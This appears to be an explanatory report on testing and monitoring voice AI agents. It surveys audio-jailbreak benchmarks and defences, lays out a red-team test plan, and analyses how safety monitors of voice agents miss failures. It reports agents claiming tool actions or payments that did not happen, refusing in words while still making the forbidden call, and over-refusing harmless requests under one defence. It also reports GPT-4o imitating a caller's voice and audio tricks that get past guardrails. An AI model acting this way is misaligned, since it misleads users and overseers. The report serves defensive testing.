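| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

Defences that use a model's internals do not always work well. ALMGuard did not help on any of the three benchmarks, perhaps because the benchmarks rely more on wording than on altered sound. SARSteer made Qwen2-Audio refuse 78% of the harmless requests, up from 37%, although its paper presents it as a remedy for excessive refusal. Simply transcribing the speech nearly eliminated unsafe answers on SACRED-Bench, which uses dialogues between several speakers, but almost doubled them on JALMBench.

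AEGIS did best, but its developers ran the comparison, and they trained it on jailbreaks while the transcription step and the prompt had no such training. They also left out guard models that listen to the audio. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* proposes one that examines speech, other sounds and text together from outside the model. The paper reports that combinations of speech and other sounds still got past Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% of the time with its safety guardrails fully on. Until someone tests such a guard against an internal probe trained on the same data, it remains unclear whether outside checks are enough for harmful requests. Outside checks are the more practical choice for anyone who does not control the model.

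Outside checks cannot replace internal ones when a developer has to explain a mistake. If an agent moves fifty dollars when the caller said "fifteen", a guard can't determine whether the agent misheard the number or filled in the tool call wrongly. A developer who has kept the audio, the conversation and the exact version of the model could recompute the model's internal vectors and check which number they represent. The developer doesn't need an instant answer, and false alarms matter less because a person is already investigating. Researchers have not yet shown how often this method would find the right cause.

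## How to red-team a voice agent

Red-teaming is testing of a system, by people or programs, to find its failures before others do. A red team testing a text chatbot mostly varies the words, but one testing a voice agent also has to vary the sound and the timing. Each new condition multiplies the number of tests. No team can test every combination, so it helps to know which conditions have changed models' behaviour in published work.

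### What to vary

The evidence is strongest for language. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the RedVox benchmark, which covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Across eight models, 5.1% of answers to English requests were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages. In JALMBench, by contrast, changing the language generally made harmful answers less common, but many of the models tested were older and may not have understood the other languages well enough to answer. All eight RedVox models support all five languages, so RedVox is the better guide to a current product.

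Voice and accent matter little on average but a lot for some models. In JALMBench, changing the synthetic voice roughly doubled the attack success rate against Qwen2-Audio. RedVox found the largest accent effect in GPT-realtime-2, which more often gave non-native English speakers harmless answers to something they had not asked. A team that counts only unsafe answers would miss that these callers get worse service. Age is also worth testing, because in VoxSafeBench, Gemini 3 Pro often failed to adjust its answers for children.

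The evidence on emotion is indirect. Peng and Nuchged found that models often register a speaker's tone without using it. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) says its synthetic test voices might not capture intonation and emotional tone. Neither source measured whether a model refuses less often when the caller is crying or shouting. A crisis line should test this anyway, but a parcel-tracking line could reasonably test it last.

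Background audio can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the audio is silent. Savoldi and colleagues gave models harmful requests in writing, then repeated them with an unrelated audio clip attached. The clips, one of which was silent, raised Voxtral's share of harmful answers by up to 20 percentage points. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, noise nearly doubled SALMONN-13B's rate of harmful answers but hardly affected GPT-4o-Audio.

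The device and the room affect which sounds reach the model, so it helps to test with real equipment. Zhang, Hu and Sun found that a model trained to ignore bystanders also ignored many of the wearer's own commands when they sounded distant. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* lists telephone support among the model's strengths, but a traditional phone line carries little above 3,400 hertz, less than half the range that Whisper's samples can represent. Tests with studio-quality files are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will handle callers on a landline.

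Interruption is worth testing because of how the products work, although none of these benchmarks measures whether interrupting a model weakens its refusals. In GPT-Live, an interruption does not cancel a task already running in the backend. A tester can say "no, stop" halfway through a transfer and check whether the transfer stops.

The evidence for testing long conversations is somewhat better. OpenAI reports that its recordings of real users often include longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model towards unsafe answers. GPT-Live also replaces most of a very long conversation with a shortened history, so a tester should check whether a restriction agreed at the start of the call still holds after that replacement.

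Finally, the harm a failure can cause depends on which tools the agent can use. OpenAI judged that the GPT-Live models themselves posed a highly constrained cybersecurity risk at launch, partly because they could not run code and had little access to tools without delegating. It promised to reassess before enabling more tools. A business that connects its own payment system is also adding a tool, so it needs to reassess the risk too.

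### GPT-Live on real recordings and synthetic speech

OpenAI tested GPT-Live in July 2026 with two sets of spoken requests. The first came from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. For the second, OpenAI wrote difficult cases based on its safety policies and converted them to speech.

In the table, the score before each arrow is for a model behind Advanced Voice Mode, and the score after it is for that model's GPT-Live successor. Higher scores are better. In its card for the text model GPT-5.1, OpenAI calls its main measure "not_unsafe", meaning that its policies did not disallow the output. The GPT-Live scores probably mean the same.

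| Category | Recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Recordings, mini | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
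| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |

Results for illicit behaviour improved greatly on both sets. On recordings, the larger model's failure rate fell from 26% to 3%. In other categories, the measured effect of the upgrade differed considerably between the two sets. GPT-Live-1's average score across the six categories they share rose by 0.22 on synthetic speech but only 0.04 on recordings.

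OpenAI says the sets cover different risks. The synthetic requests are constructed to be clear, and some are rare in real use. Real users' requests are more ambiguous, and the resulting failures can be subtler and less severe. Good results on the synthetic requests therefore show that safety training carries over to clear cases, but OpenAI cautions that they may not predict behaviour in production.

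GPT-Live-1 got worse in only one category, emotional reliance (a user's unhealthy dependence on the agent), and this fits the explanation. Its score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on recordings but rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic speech. Dependence probably shows more over a long conversation than in a single constructed request.

OpenAI describes the drop as slight and not statistically significant. It does not publish the number of requests, but a drop of this size would be significant under the usual test for two separate samples if each model had more than about 270 requests. The set was therefore probably smaller, and a small set can easily miss a real decline. OpenAI also built the recordings set around cases that the old models handled imperfectly, so a new model that was no safer but had different weaknesses would tend to score higher on it. GPT-Live-1 had this advantage and still scored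 lower on emotional reliance, so that category is worth testing again with more recordings.

Because of the same selection, none of these scores is a failure rate for ordinary calls, as OpenAI points out. OpenAI also writes that it transcribes the recordings, generates the model's response and evaluates it, which leaves open whether the model answered the recording or the transcript. If it answered the transcript, the test used real users' words but not their voices. For the synthetic set, OpenAI says explicitly that the models received audio.

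### The red-team rounds, and a new version

Internal and external red-teamers also tested GPT-Live in several languages, with the checks around the model switched off. They first tested a version without safety training as a baseline, then completed two more rounds as OpenAI added protections. The tests covered child-like voices, impersonation, speaker identification, identification of sensitive traits, self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and altered audio.

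By starting that early, OpenAI learned where training was needed. It used the first findings to focus its work on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation already complied with policy. OpenAI concludes that the later rounds confirmed that its mitigations were robust, but it doesn't give the number of testers, attempts or failures. On recordings, results got slightly worse for GPT-Live-1 on emotional reliance and for the mini model on sexual content. The conclusion may be right for self-harm, where results improved on both sets, but for emotional reliance it is stronger than the published evidence supports.

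Testing with the outer checks off makes sense for measuring the model itself. OpenAI does this when it evaluates the text model GPT-5.5 Instant, so that the model's own behaviour has to meet the standard. But callers use the whole product, so a developer should also test with the checks on. Running both tests shows which requests are blocked only by an outer filter and would get through if someone turned it off.

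The July results also apply only to the July models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) that OpenAI describes the new version as better at following instructions. Better instruction-following is useful to a business, but it is also a reason to repeat the injection tests, because Hou and colleagues found signs that models that follow instructions well are more easily diverted by instructions from someone else.

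### What GPT-4o's testers did in 2024

OpenAI disclosed much more about the people who tested its first single-model voice system. More than 100 external red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o from March to June 2024. The tests became more realistic in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, one request at a time |
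| 2 | 30 | Versions with early protections, in single requests and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with better protections, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions, in live conversation through the iPhone app |

The testing showed that, on rare occasions, the model imitated the voice of the person talking to it, a failure that no text test could have found. In one example, it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the red-teamer's. OpenAI then built a classifier to compare the outgoing voice with the approved one and cut off the reply if they differed. In internal tests, the classifier detected every meaningful deviation.

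Red-teamers' findings also became repeatable tests. One test checked whether the model declined to identify people from their voices when it should. The early version declined in 83% of those cases and the released version in 98%. Another test covered guesses about a speaker's personal traits. The model should refuse to judge intelligence but may cautiously describe an accent. Accuracy on this test rose from 60% to 84%.

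Most of GPT-4o's numerical safety tests were text tests read out by a speech synthesiser. The model avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and 100% in speech, and avoided needless refusals 89% of the time in text and 91% in speech. OpenAI took this as evidence that refusals carried over strongly to speech, but acknowledged that such tests might not represent background noise, people talking over each other, or different intonations.

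The older GPT-4o card is more informative about who tested what, while the GPT-Live card is more informative about results by category. Neither of GPT-Live's tables breaks down the results by language, accent or type of voice.

Most other developers publish less. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation for 38 instruction-following speech models, four of them proprietary. Only 11 documented a safety evaluation and named the languages it covered. Three more discussed safety without naming languages. Three of the 38 reported any evaluation beyond English. The broadest tested Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal with spoken requests in eight languages, but Microsoft did not release the data, so nobody else can repeat the test.

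### RedVox and the people who recorded it

Fifty-two researchers from seven European institutions wrote and recorded requests for RedVox, published in June 2026. They adapted material from two text benchmarks, one on dangerous or criminal acts and the other on stereotypes. In the spoken version of a request, a person reads the harmful content aloud and a short written question follows. In the written version, the whole request is text and the audio contains only silence or noise.

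RedVox grades answers in more detail than safe or unsafe. An answer is "safe by accident" if the model misunderstood the request and replied harmlessly to something else, and "controversial" if it is neither fully benign nor clearly harmful. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9% of its answers were safe by accident. A later version that understands speech better could answer some of those requests unsafely.

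The three proprietary models (GPT-realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) gave unsafe answers at most 3.1% of the time, and Qwen3-Omni was close behind at 3.4%. Voxtral gave them about a quarter of the time, and up to 28% of the time in Spanish and French, 15 points more than in English. The other open models were Qwen2-Audio, Gemma 4 and Phi-4-Multimodal. Under the worst conditions, 44% of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers were unsafe or controversial, despite Microsoft's unusually broad safety testing.

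Requests about stereotypes drew the most controversial answers. Models readily supported flattering generalisations, such as the claim that Germans are always punctual, and one invented anecdotes to support the claim that men cannot wash dishes. A red team that tests only dangerous requests would miss these answers.

Savoldi and colleagues conclude that speech is the most vulnerable form of input. The open models generally gave harmful answers more often when irrelevant audio was added to a written request, and more often still when part of the request was spoken. The first comparison isolates the effect of adding audio because the written request is identical. The second changes the wording as well as the medium, because the spoken form splits the request between a recording and a written question. RedVox also has no requests made entirely in speech and no conversations longer than one turn.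 Because it has no harmless requests either, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Recording the requests was harder on the participants than writing them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 61.5% (probably 24 of 39 respondents, a total that fits all the published percentages) said they were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable with the release of recordings of them voicing harmful content. More than half (56.4%) said that speaking a harmful request made them feel more personally responsible for it than writing it, and another 23.1% said it probably did. Many also feared that someone would recognise their voice, and some had trouble finding a private place to speak.

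The participants were researchers who volunteered and thought the work was important, so paid testers with less choice may well find making the recordings more uncomfortable. Savoldi and colleagues gave each person a limited set of requests, encouraged short sessions and breaks, and let people skip anything. They asked for consent to release the recordings separately from consent to take part, and only half the participants agreed to release. The public version therefore has 26 voices and 3,414 of the original 6,118 entries, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A company that keeps its recordings private avoids the problem of release, but its testers can still find them uncomfortable to make.

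### Human and synthetic voices

Synthetic speech can supply thousands of requests in a chosen accent without people having to record them. It seems to be an adequate substitute for human speech when the requests are scripted, judging by the comparisons in JALMBench and VoxSafeBench.

The GPT-4o system card reports that the model's refusals did not vary across 27 voices from many countries. OpenAI used samples of those voices to generate synthetic speech, so the result is evidence about the sound and accent of a voice, but not about how people hesitate, mumble or correct themselves. RedVox uses natural voices, but it has the same limitation because its participants read out prepared sentences.

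Developers also can't tell whether synthetic speech causes the gap between GPT-Live's two test sets, because the sets differ in content and conversation length as well as in the source of the voice. A developer could test this by having actors re-record a sample of real calls word for word, then comparing the model's answers to the recordings with its answers to synthetic versions of the same calls.

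Until someone does this, it makes sense to use synthetic voices for breadth and people for spontaneous speech. Child-like voices are an exception because no child should record sexual or violent requests. Testers need synthetic voices or adult actors for these, and should treat the results as an approximation.

### People and automated red-teaming

Programs can search for failures far faster than people can. *ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used automated red-teaming on four audio-language models and found failures for between 68.1% and 87.9% of 520 harmful objectives. These figures are high partly because the program could revise its attempts after seeing the model's responses. A product's ordinary users would encounter such failures much less often.

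Human testers still have an advantage over automated attackers in conversation. In *Aegis*, three human callers got past identity checks more often than the automated attacker did. People can also notice failures they weren't told to look for. A program that scored only the words of GPT-4o's replies would have missed the imitated voice.

This suggests that people should explore first and describe what went wrong, and programs should then repeat each kind of failure often enough to measure it. OpenAI followed roughly this order with GPT-4o. People should explore again after each major change, since a program will mostly search for failures that people have already described.

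### Does the judge hear the audio?

In most large tests, a language model reads text to judge whether each answer is a failure. Savoldi and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the written part of the request, a Whisper transcript of any speech, and the tested model's answer. They preferred transcripts because judges that listen to audio currently perform worse.

On 250 answers that people also labelled, the judge scored 0.94 (where 1 is perfect) for detecting misunderstandings and 0.89 for separating safe answers from the rest. Its score fell to 0.79 when it had to distinguish controversial answers from unsafe ones. People also found this difficult, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 with two categories and 0.65 with three. Small differences between models in the share of "unsafe" answers may therefore reflect how the judge separates controversial answers from unsafe ones.

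*ARENA* (He et al.) uses one judge to guide the search and a separate judge for the final verdict. The final judge reads the intended content of the audio and the model's own account of what it heard. This separation matters for any automated red team, because a search guided by its final judge can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes and report failures that are not real.

A judge that reads only the transcript works well for a spoken recipe for poison, because the harm is in the words. It cannot detect whether the agent answered a sobbing caller in a cheerful voice, spoke over a plea for help, or copied the caller's voice. The transcript also doesn't show that a caller sounded like a child unless someone adds a note. OpenAI scored only the text of GPT-4o's replies in most tests, but it used separate audio classifiers for voice imitation and warned that a transcript may leave out noises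 and sound effects.

People should listen to both sides of the call to catch failures of tone or timing. They should include some calls that the text judge passed, to find the failures it misses. The judge needs the log of tool calls to check the agent's actions.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a team makes n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that would make such luck only 5% likely:

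(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 300 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1% (for n = 300, p is 0.0099). This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A service that receives 2,000 harmful requests a week would give 20 unsafe answers a week at a 1% rate.

The limit applies to each group separately. If the 300 tests cover six accents with 50 tests each, the limit for any one accent is 5.8%. A team that wants to claim a rate below 1% for callers with Indian accents needs 300 tests with Indian accents, whatever the results for everyone else.

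Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If it has that rate in each of 20 groups, about one group will show no failures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% in all 20, the team needs roughly 600 tests in each group, with no failures.

The tests must also be independent. Thirty requests read in ten similar voices make 300 recordings, but if the model treats every version of a request alike, they amount to only 30 tests, and the limit is 9.5%. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that failures cluster on particular requests, so new requests usually add more information than new recordings of old ones.

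The strength of this evidence also depends on how many failures the judge detects. If it detects only half, finding no failures in 300 tests is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%. If the judge reads transcripts, it may miss every failure that is in the tone of voice, and the 300 tests then provide no evidence about how often those failures occur.

A team needs more tests to compare groups than to find failures. If the true rates of unsafe responses were 5% in English and 10% in Spanish, close to the averages in RedVox, the team would need about 430 requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

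Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Six voices, four backgrounds and three devices make 72 combinations, or 21,600 tests at 300 each. A smaller design gives all 300 requests to each of the six voices and rotates the backgrounds and devices among them. This takes 1,800 tests and still gives every voice, background and device at least 300. However, each pairing of a voice with a background gets only 75 tests, so a failure confined to one pairing could occur almost 4% of the time and go unnoticed.

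### A test plan

Suppose a bank is about to launch an English and Spanish phone agent that can answer questions, block cards and transfer money. The following plan uses dummy accounts, so a successful attack harms nobody.

1. Define failures before testing, and count forbidden tool calls as well as unsafe speech. The evidence is *Mind the GAP*, the study cited by Wang, Kang and colleagues, in which models refused in words but made the call anyway.

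2. Let people explore first, in live calls with the real tools. Three human callers outperformed the automated attacker in *Aegis*, and OpenAI learned of GPT-4o's voice imitation during testing before release.

3. Write at least 300 different harmful requests, including requests for account secrets. The number comes from the 1% limit above. The secrets are there because Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them far more often in speech than in text in VoxSafeBench.

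4. Add harmless requests that sound similar, such as a customer asking how card fraud works. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a defensive prompt made models refuse 46% of harmless requests.

5. Give each request as text, as text with silent audio, and as speech. If only the speech fails, the team knows where to look. Savoldi and colleagues found that even silence can increase harmful answers.

6. Run the full set in both languages, with native speakers checking the Spanish wording. RedVox's unsafe rate was about twice as high outside English. Record misunderstandings separately, as RedVox does, so that they do not count as refusals.

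7. Rotate synthetic voices of different ages and accents, then repeat a sample with adult volunteers speaking freely. JALMBench supports the first part, because some models' results changed sharply with the voice. The second rests on the limits that OpenAI acknowledged in its own synthetic tests. Volunteers should have the protections that RedVox's participants had, including the right to skip a request.

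8. Place some calls over real phone lines, with traffic, a television or a second person in the room. Cheng and colleagues' noise tests support the first of these sounds, and Zhang, Hu and Sun's tests with bystanders support the last. The evidence for phone lines is only that they remove part of the sound.

9. Interrupt the agent during transfers, and repeat refused requests late in long calls. OpenAI found persistent attempts of this kind in its users' recordings. For interruption, the evidence is OpenAI's documentation of how delegated tasks continue, and no published failure rate exists to compare with the bank's result.

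10. Have a text judge score every answer and people listen to a random sample, including calls that the judge passed. RedVox's check on 250 answers is a reasonable model for the first comparison, although it did not test tone of voice.

11. Run the tests with the outer safeguards off and then on, and repeat them whenever the voice model, the backend or the tools change. OpenAI red-teamed GPT-Live without those safeguards, and its card attributes the safety of delegated work to whichever model does that work.

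## Monitoring a voice agent in use

A red team knows which of its calls are attacks, but once the bank's agent goes live, harmful calls arrive unlabelled among thousands of ordinary ones. Monitoring software has to find them, either during the call or afterwards, and can check the transcript, the audio, or the agent's tool calls and their results.

| What the monitor checks | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
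|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Harmful or forbidden words on either side | Tone, age, other sounds, and words the transcription model got wrong | Little, if a transcript already exists |
| Sound | A child's voice, slurred speech, a scream, an agent speaking in the wrong voice | Harm that lies in the meaning of the words | Computing, and the analysis of people's voices |
| Actions | A transfer without consent, a payment the agent wrongly said it had made | Harm done purely by talking | Someone has to write the rules |

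### The case for the transcript

Transcripts take much less storage than audio. Ten minutes of speech is about 1,500 words, or 9 kilobytes, while the uncompressed audio at Whisper's sampling rate takes about 19 megabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. A reviewer can search a million transcripts for one phrase, and two reviewers who disagree about a call can point to the same line. Developers can also reuse guard models that they already run on text.

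Text judges can be very good at this work. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, took 100 harmless synthetic dialogues and rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. This produced 24,000 versions, which several models scored from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If s₀ is a judge's average score for the harmless originals and sᵢ its average at severity i, then

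sensitivity = the smallest value of s₀ − sᵢ over the five levels.

Llama 3.1, which reads only text, reached 0.457 with exact transcripts. The best of the three audio-language models in the same comparison reached 0.280.

A transcript is enough for monitoring a voice agent if it matches what the voice model received, if the risk comes from the words themselves, and if it arrives in time to act on.

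### Does the transcript match the call?

In a cascade, the transcript is the language model's input, so it shows exactly what text the model received. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a separate model transcribes the caller's audio, so the transcript may differ from how the voice model interpreted it. This transcription is off by default, according to OpenAI's *server events* developer reference, so developers who don't turn it on have no text of the caller's speech to monitor.

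Speech recognition misses more words from some callers than from others. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of live dictation, tested two deployments of Whisper on whispered speech and found that one missed 30.5% of the words and the other 10.4%. People whisper when they don't want someone nearby to overhear, so on a crisis line the missing words may be the most important ones.

Even a few transcription errors can make a monitor less sensitive. When Ivry and Watanabe replaced the exact transcripts with ones from a large version of Whisper, Llama's sensitivity fell from 0.457 to 0.282, although Whisper got fewer than 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. They suggest that few words in a dialogue reveal the danger, so losing one can hide it. This may not be the whole explanation, because a smaller version of Whisper made more than twice as many errors in those turns and Llama did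 no worse with its transcripts (0.288). A developer should test the monitor on transcripts from the speech recognition system it will use.

The agent's side of the transcript can be wrong too. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes GPT-Realtime-2 speaking nonsense that never appeared in the logged text. This is one unconfirmed report, but a monitor that reads only text would have missed the fault.

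Voice agents may also misreport what they said before an interruption. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) describes a test in which real-time speech models counted aloud until someone interrupted, then were asked for the last number they had spoken. None of them gave it reliably. So if a customer interrupts the bank's agent while it is explaining a fee, the agent's own account of what it disclosed is poor evidence.

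### Do the words carry the risk?

A transcript can reveal the risk when someone asks for a recipe for poison, but not when the risk is only in the sound. For VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues wrote requests that are harmless as text but risky when heard. In one example, a person with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. When a written note described the slurring, the best text models responded appropriately every time. From the audio alone, Gemini 3 Pro took the speaker's condition into account in 76.1% of such cases and GPT-4o-Audio in 2.7%. When a model ignores the slurring, a transcript monitor would pass the exchange because the text contains only an ordinary question and a correct answer.

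These are constructed cases, so they don't show how often such risks occur. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from TikTok, gives better evidence on that. It uses three months of real videos and live streams in more than 100 languages. One test set had about 45,500 items, 12% of which broke a policy on sexual content. The other had 117,403 items, 8% of which broke a policy on violence. At least three people labelled each item.

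The researchers compared a model that received transcripts with one that received the audio, and gave both the same contextual information. They scored each model by the area under its precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that are flagged. A perfect model scores 1, while random flagging scores about 0.12 on the first set and 0.08 on the second.

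| What the model received | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, with the main vision-language model frozen | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, with the whole model adapted | 0.554 | 0.580 |

The full gain was 0.107 for sexual content but 0.021 for violence, where the 95% intervals for transcript and audio overlap heavily. Less than half of the larger gain came from replacing the transcript with audio, and the rest came with further training. Some of it may also reflect words that were lost in transcription but are present in the audio. The study supports adding audio for some policies, but it does not show that tone of voice explains the gain.

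Ye and colleagues also found that better transcription did not mean better moderation. With the same training budget, a version trained mainly to recognise speech had a transcription error rate of 20.3% across languages, compared with 29.9% for a version trained more on reasoning about sound. But it scored lower on moderating sexual content, at 0.459 against 0.565.

AudioGuard, which checks sound and words separately, shows much larger gains. A developer can write a rule that fires only if two scores are high, such as those for a child's voice and sexual content, and can change the rule without retraining either part. Kang and colleagues report that, on the speech in their own benchmark, AudioGuard got both the sound and the content right for 83.2% of clips, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3 and 28.9% for GPT-Audio.

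That gap is partly due to the benchmark, which contains unsafe clips chosen because transcript checks had missed them. On Nemotron's safety recordings, which other researchers made, AudioGuard scored 91.3% and Gemini 3 scored 90.0%. Some of the published figures also conflict. On a set of cloned voices, AudioGuard reportedly got both parts right for 89.0% of clips but the sound part right for only 79.0%, which is impossible if the clips and the scoring were the same. The design is sensible, but buyers should measure its accuracy themselves.

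### Does adding sound help the monitor?

A monitor that receives the sound may still make poor use of it. Ivry and Watanabe found that adding audio to exact transcripts improved Qwen2-Audio's ranking of dialogues by severity but hardly changed its sensitivity. When they scrambled the words in the recordings while keeping the rhythm and loudness of the speech, tone still affected some judges, but the direction and size of the effect varied by model and measure. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that receives tone will be stricter with a threatening voice.

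*When Text Misleads* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) presents 501 multiple-choice questions about 117 spoken dialogues. In 168 of them, the transcript and the voice point to the same answer, and text models were right more than 90% of the time. In the other 333, the transcript suggests a plausible answer that the voice contradicts, and text models were right only 33% to 48% of the time. Models that received the audio scored about the same on these questions, at 34% to 47%, and chose the misleading answer 30% to 40% of the time. The researchers looked for passages where the transcript misleads, so these scores do not show how common such passages are.

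Lu and colleagues then gave text models a written description of the speakers' tone, timing and hesitations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 47.7% to 50.5% where words and voice conflict, but fell from 96.4% to 88.7% where they agree. On these figures, the description helps overall only if words and voice conflict in more than about 73% of cases. In most customer calls, people presumably sound roughly as their words suggest, so a general description of tone could make a monitor worse.

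A narrower written cue worked better in *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents, not monitors. In each of 480 scenarios, an assistant has to find the best option for a simulated customer who does not state their needs at first. The customer might say "That could work..." in a hesitant voice because something is still wrong. With the transcript alone, two audio-language models chose the best option in 14.3% of cases on average. Adding the raw audio raised this only to 15.1%. When the models first wrote down whether the customer seemed satisfied and then used that note, success rose to 39.6%.

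Liu and colleagues did not test a version that made the same judgement from the transcript alone, so some of this improvement may have nothing to do with sound. In a smaller test with text models, always labelling the customer as unsatisfied raised success from 34.8% to 53.3% by discouraging the models from stopping too early. Correct labels raised it to 68.1%, so accuracy also mattered. Liu and colleagues also used only synthetic speech.

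Together, the two studies support using detectors that each check the sound for one specific property and log the result. An entry such as "Possible child's voice at 2:14" is as easy to search and audit as the transcript, and a reviewer can check it by listening to that moment.

### Checking what the agent did

A caller's satisfaction is weak evidence that a voice agent did its job, because a customer who is told that a payment has gone through usually can't check until later. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested 14 voice agents with 4,200 simulated calls about electricity bills. A language model checked each agent's words against its tool calls and their results. The simulated customers considered 2,072 of the calls successful, but 54.2% of those failed the check. The researchers chose difficult tasks with two to four requests each, so the failure rate for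 simpler calls is probably lower.

A monitor's results also depend on which actions it checks. The agents obeyed the ban on opening an account before verification in 99.0% of calls, but made the required changes to the account in only 54.8%. A monitor that checked only for forbidden access would have passed nearly all of these calls.

Tool logs can also mislead. In three tasks, the customer had missed an instalment, but the tool that most agents consulted reported only unpaid bills and returned zero. The agents told customers they owed nothing, which matched the tool's result but was wrong. Meyer and colleagues also found missing results and events in the wrong order when they audited the logs. Checking a rule such as "consent must come before the transfer" can give the wrong result if the log reverses the two.

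*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test framework for voice agents, has rules that a bank could adapt. One flags any irreversible change the agent makes without a clear sign that the user wants that particular change. Software can easily check whether a transfer took place, but to decide whether the customer agreed to it, the software has to interpret the conversation, which again requires an accurate transcript.

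When the rules are exact, an action monitor can block a tool call that breaks them before it runs. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested such a monitor on text agents in four applications. The monitor blocked every violation and raised no alarms in 200 harmless dialogues. Its design guarantees that it catches every violation if it extracts the facts of each call correctly. The absence of alarms in 200 dialogues is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. Permissions limit what an agent can do, and this kind of monitor also checks how the agent uses the access it has.

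### Does the check finish in time?

A system can delay a tool call until it has been checked, but it cannot withdraw speech the caller has already heard. A chat application can remove an unsafe paragraph, sometimes before anyone reads it, while a caller may remember a dangerous instruction or have recorded it. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns that the transcript can also lag behind the reply. When it does, a check on the transcript comes too late to stop the first words of a bad answer.

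Studies of text models show that a guard can check a reply at different points. Waiting for the whole reply gives the guard the most context, but it then acts last. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that checking every token means running the guard constantly on fragments, which makes its decisions unstable, and proposes checking each sentence instead. In a voice agent, a cascade can check the text before synthesising it, which adds a short pause. A model that generates sound as it speaks could fall silent for several seconds if it held back a whole sentence, since a 15-word sentence takes about six seconds to say.

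A guard can also estimate from a partial reply how harmful the rest is likely to be. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains such a guard and reports more timely interventions and fewer missed unsafe replies than with a comparable guard. Such a guard can be wrong, so it will sometimes interrupt an answer that would have been harmless.

Checking audio also takes time. AudioGuard takes 1.4 seconds per clip on average, long enough for an agent to say another three or four words, and Gemini 3 takes 3.2 seconds, long enough for eight. VoiceShield is much faster, but it checks only the caller's request. Monitors on the model's internal vectors might also be fast enough, but they have not yet been proven in full-duplex conversation.

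In 2024, OpenAI used a classifier to monitor GPT-4o's voice during conversations and cut the model off if it strayed from the approved voice. OpenAI reports that the classifier had a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. A separate moderation model checked transcripts of both sides of the conversation and could block the output. OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation might stop too many harmless conversations in languages other than English.

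GPT-Live's checks can trigger a wider range of responses. If they detect something potentially unsafe, OpenAI's system can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. For biological and chemical risks, it may also degrade service for users who repeatedly abuse it. The system card gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or delays for these checks, so customers can't tell how much of an unsafe answer a caller is likely to hear before the system interrupts.

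A range of responses makes sense because alarms differ in certainty and a mistaken response can do harm. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but hanging up on someone in distress could be dangerous. After an interruption, the safety message should be clear on its own, since the model may not have a record of how much of its previous answer the caller heard.

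### One harmful call in 10,000

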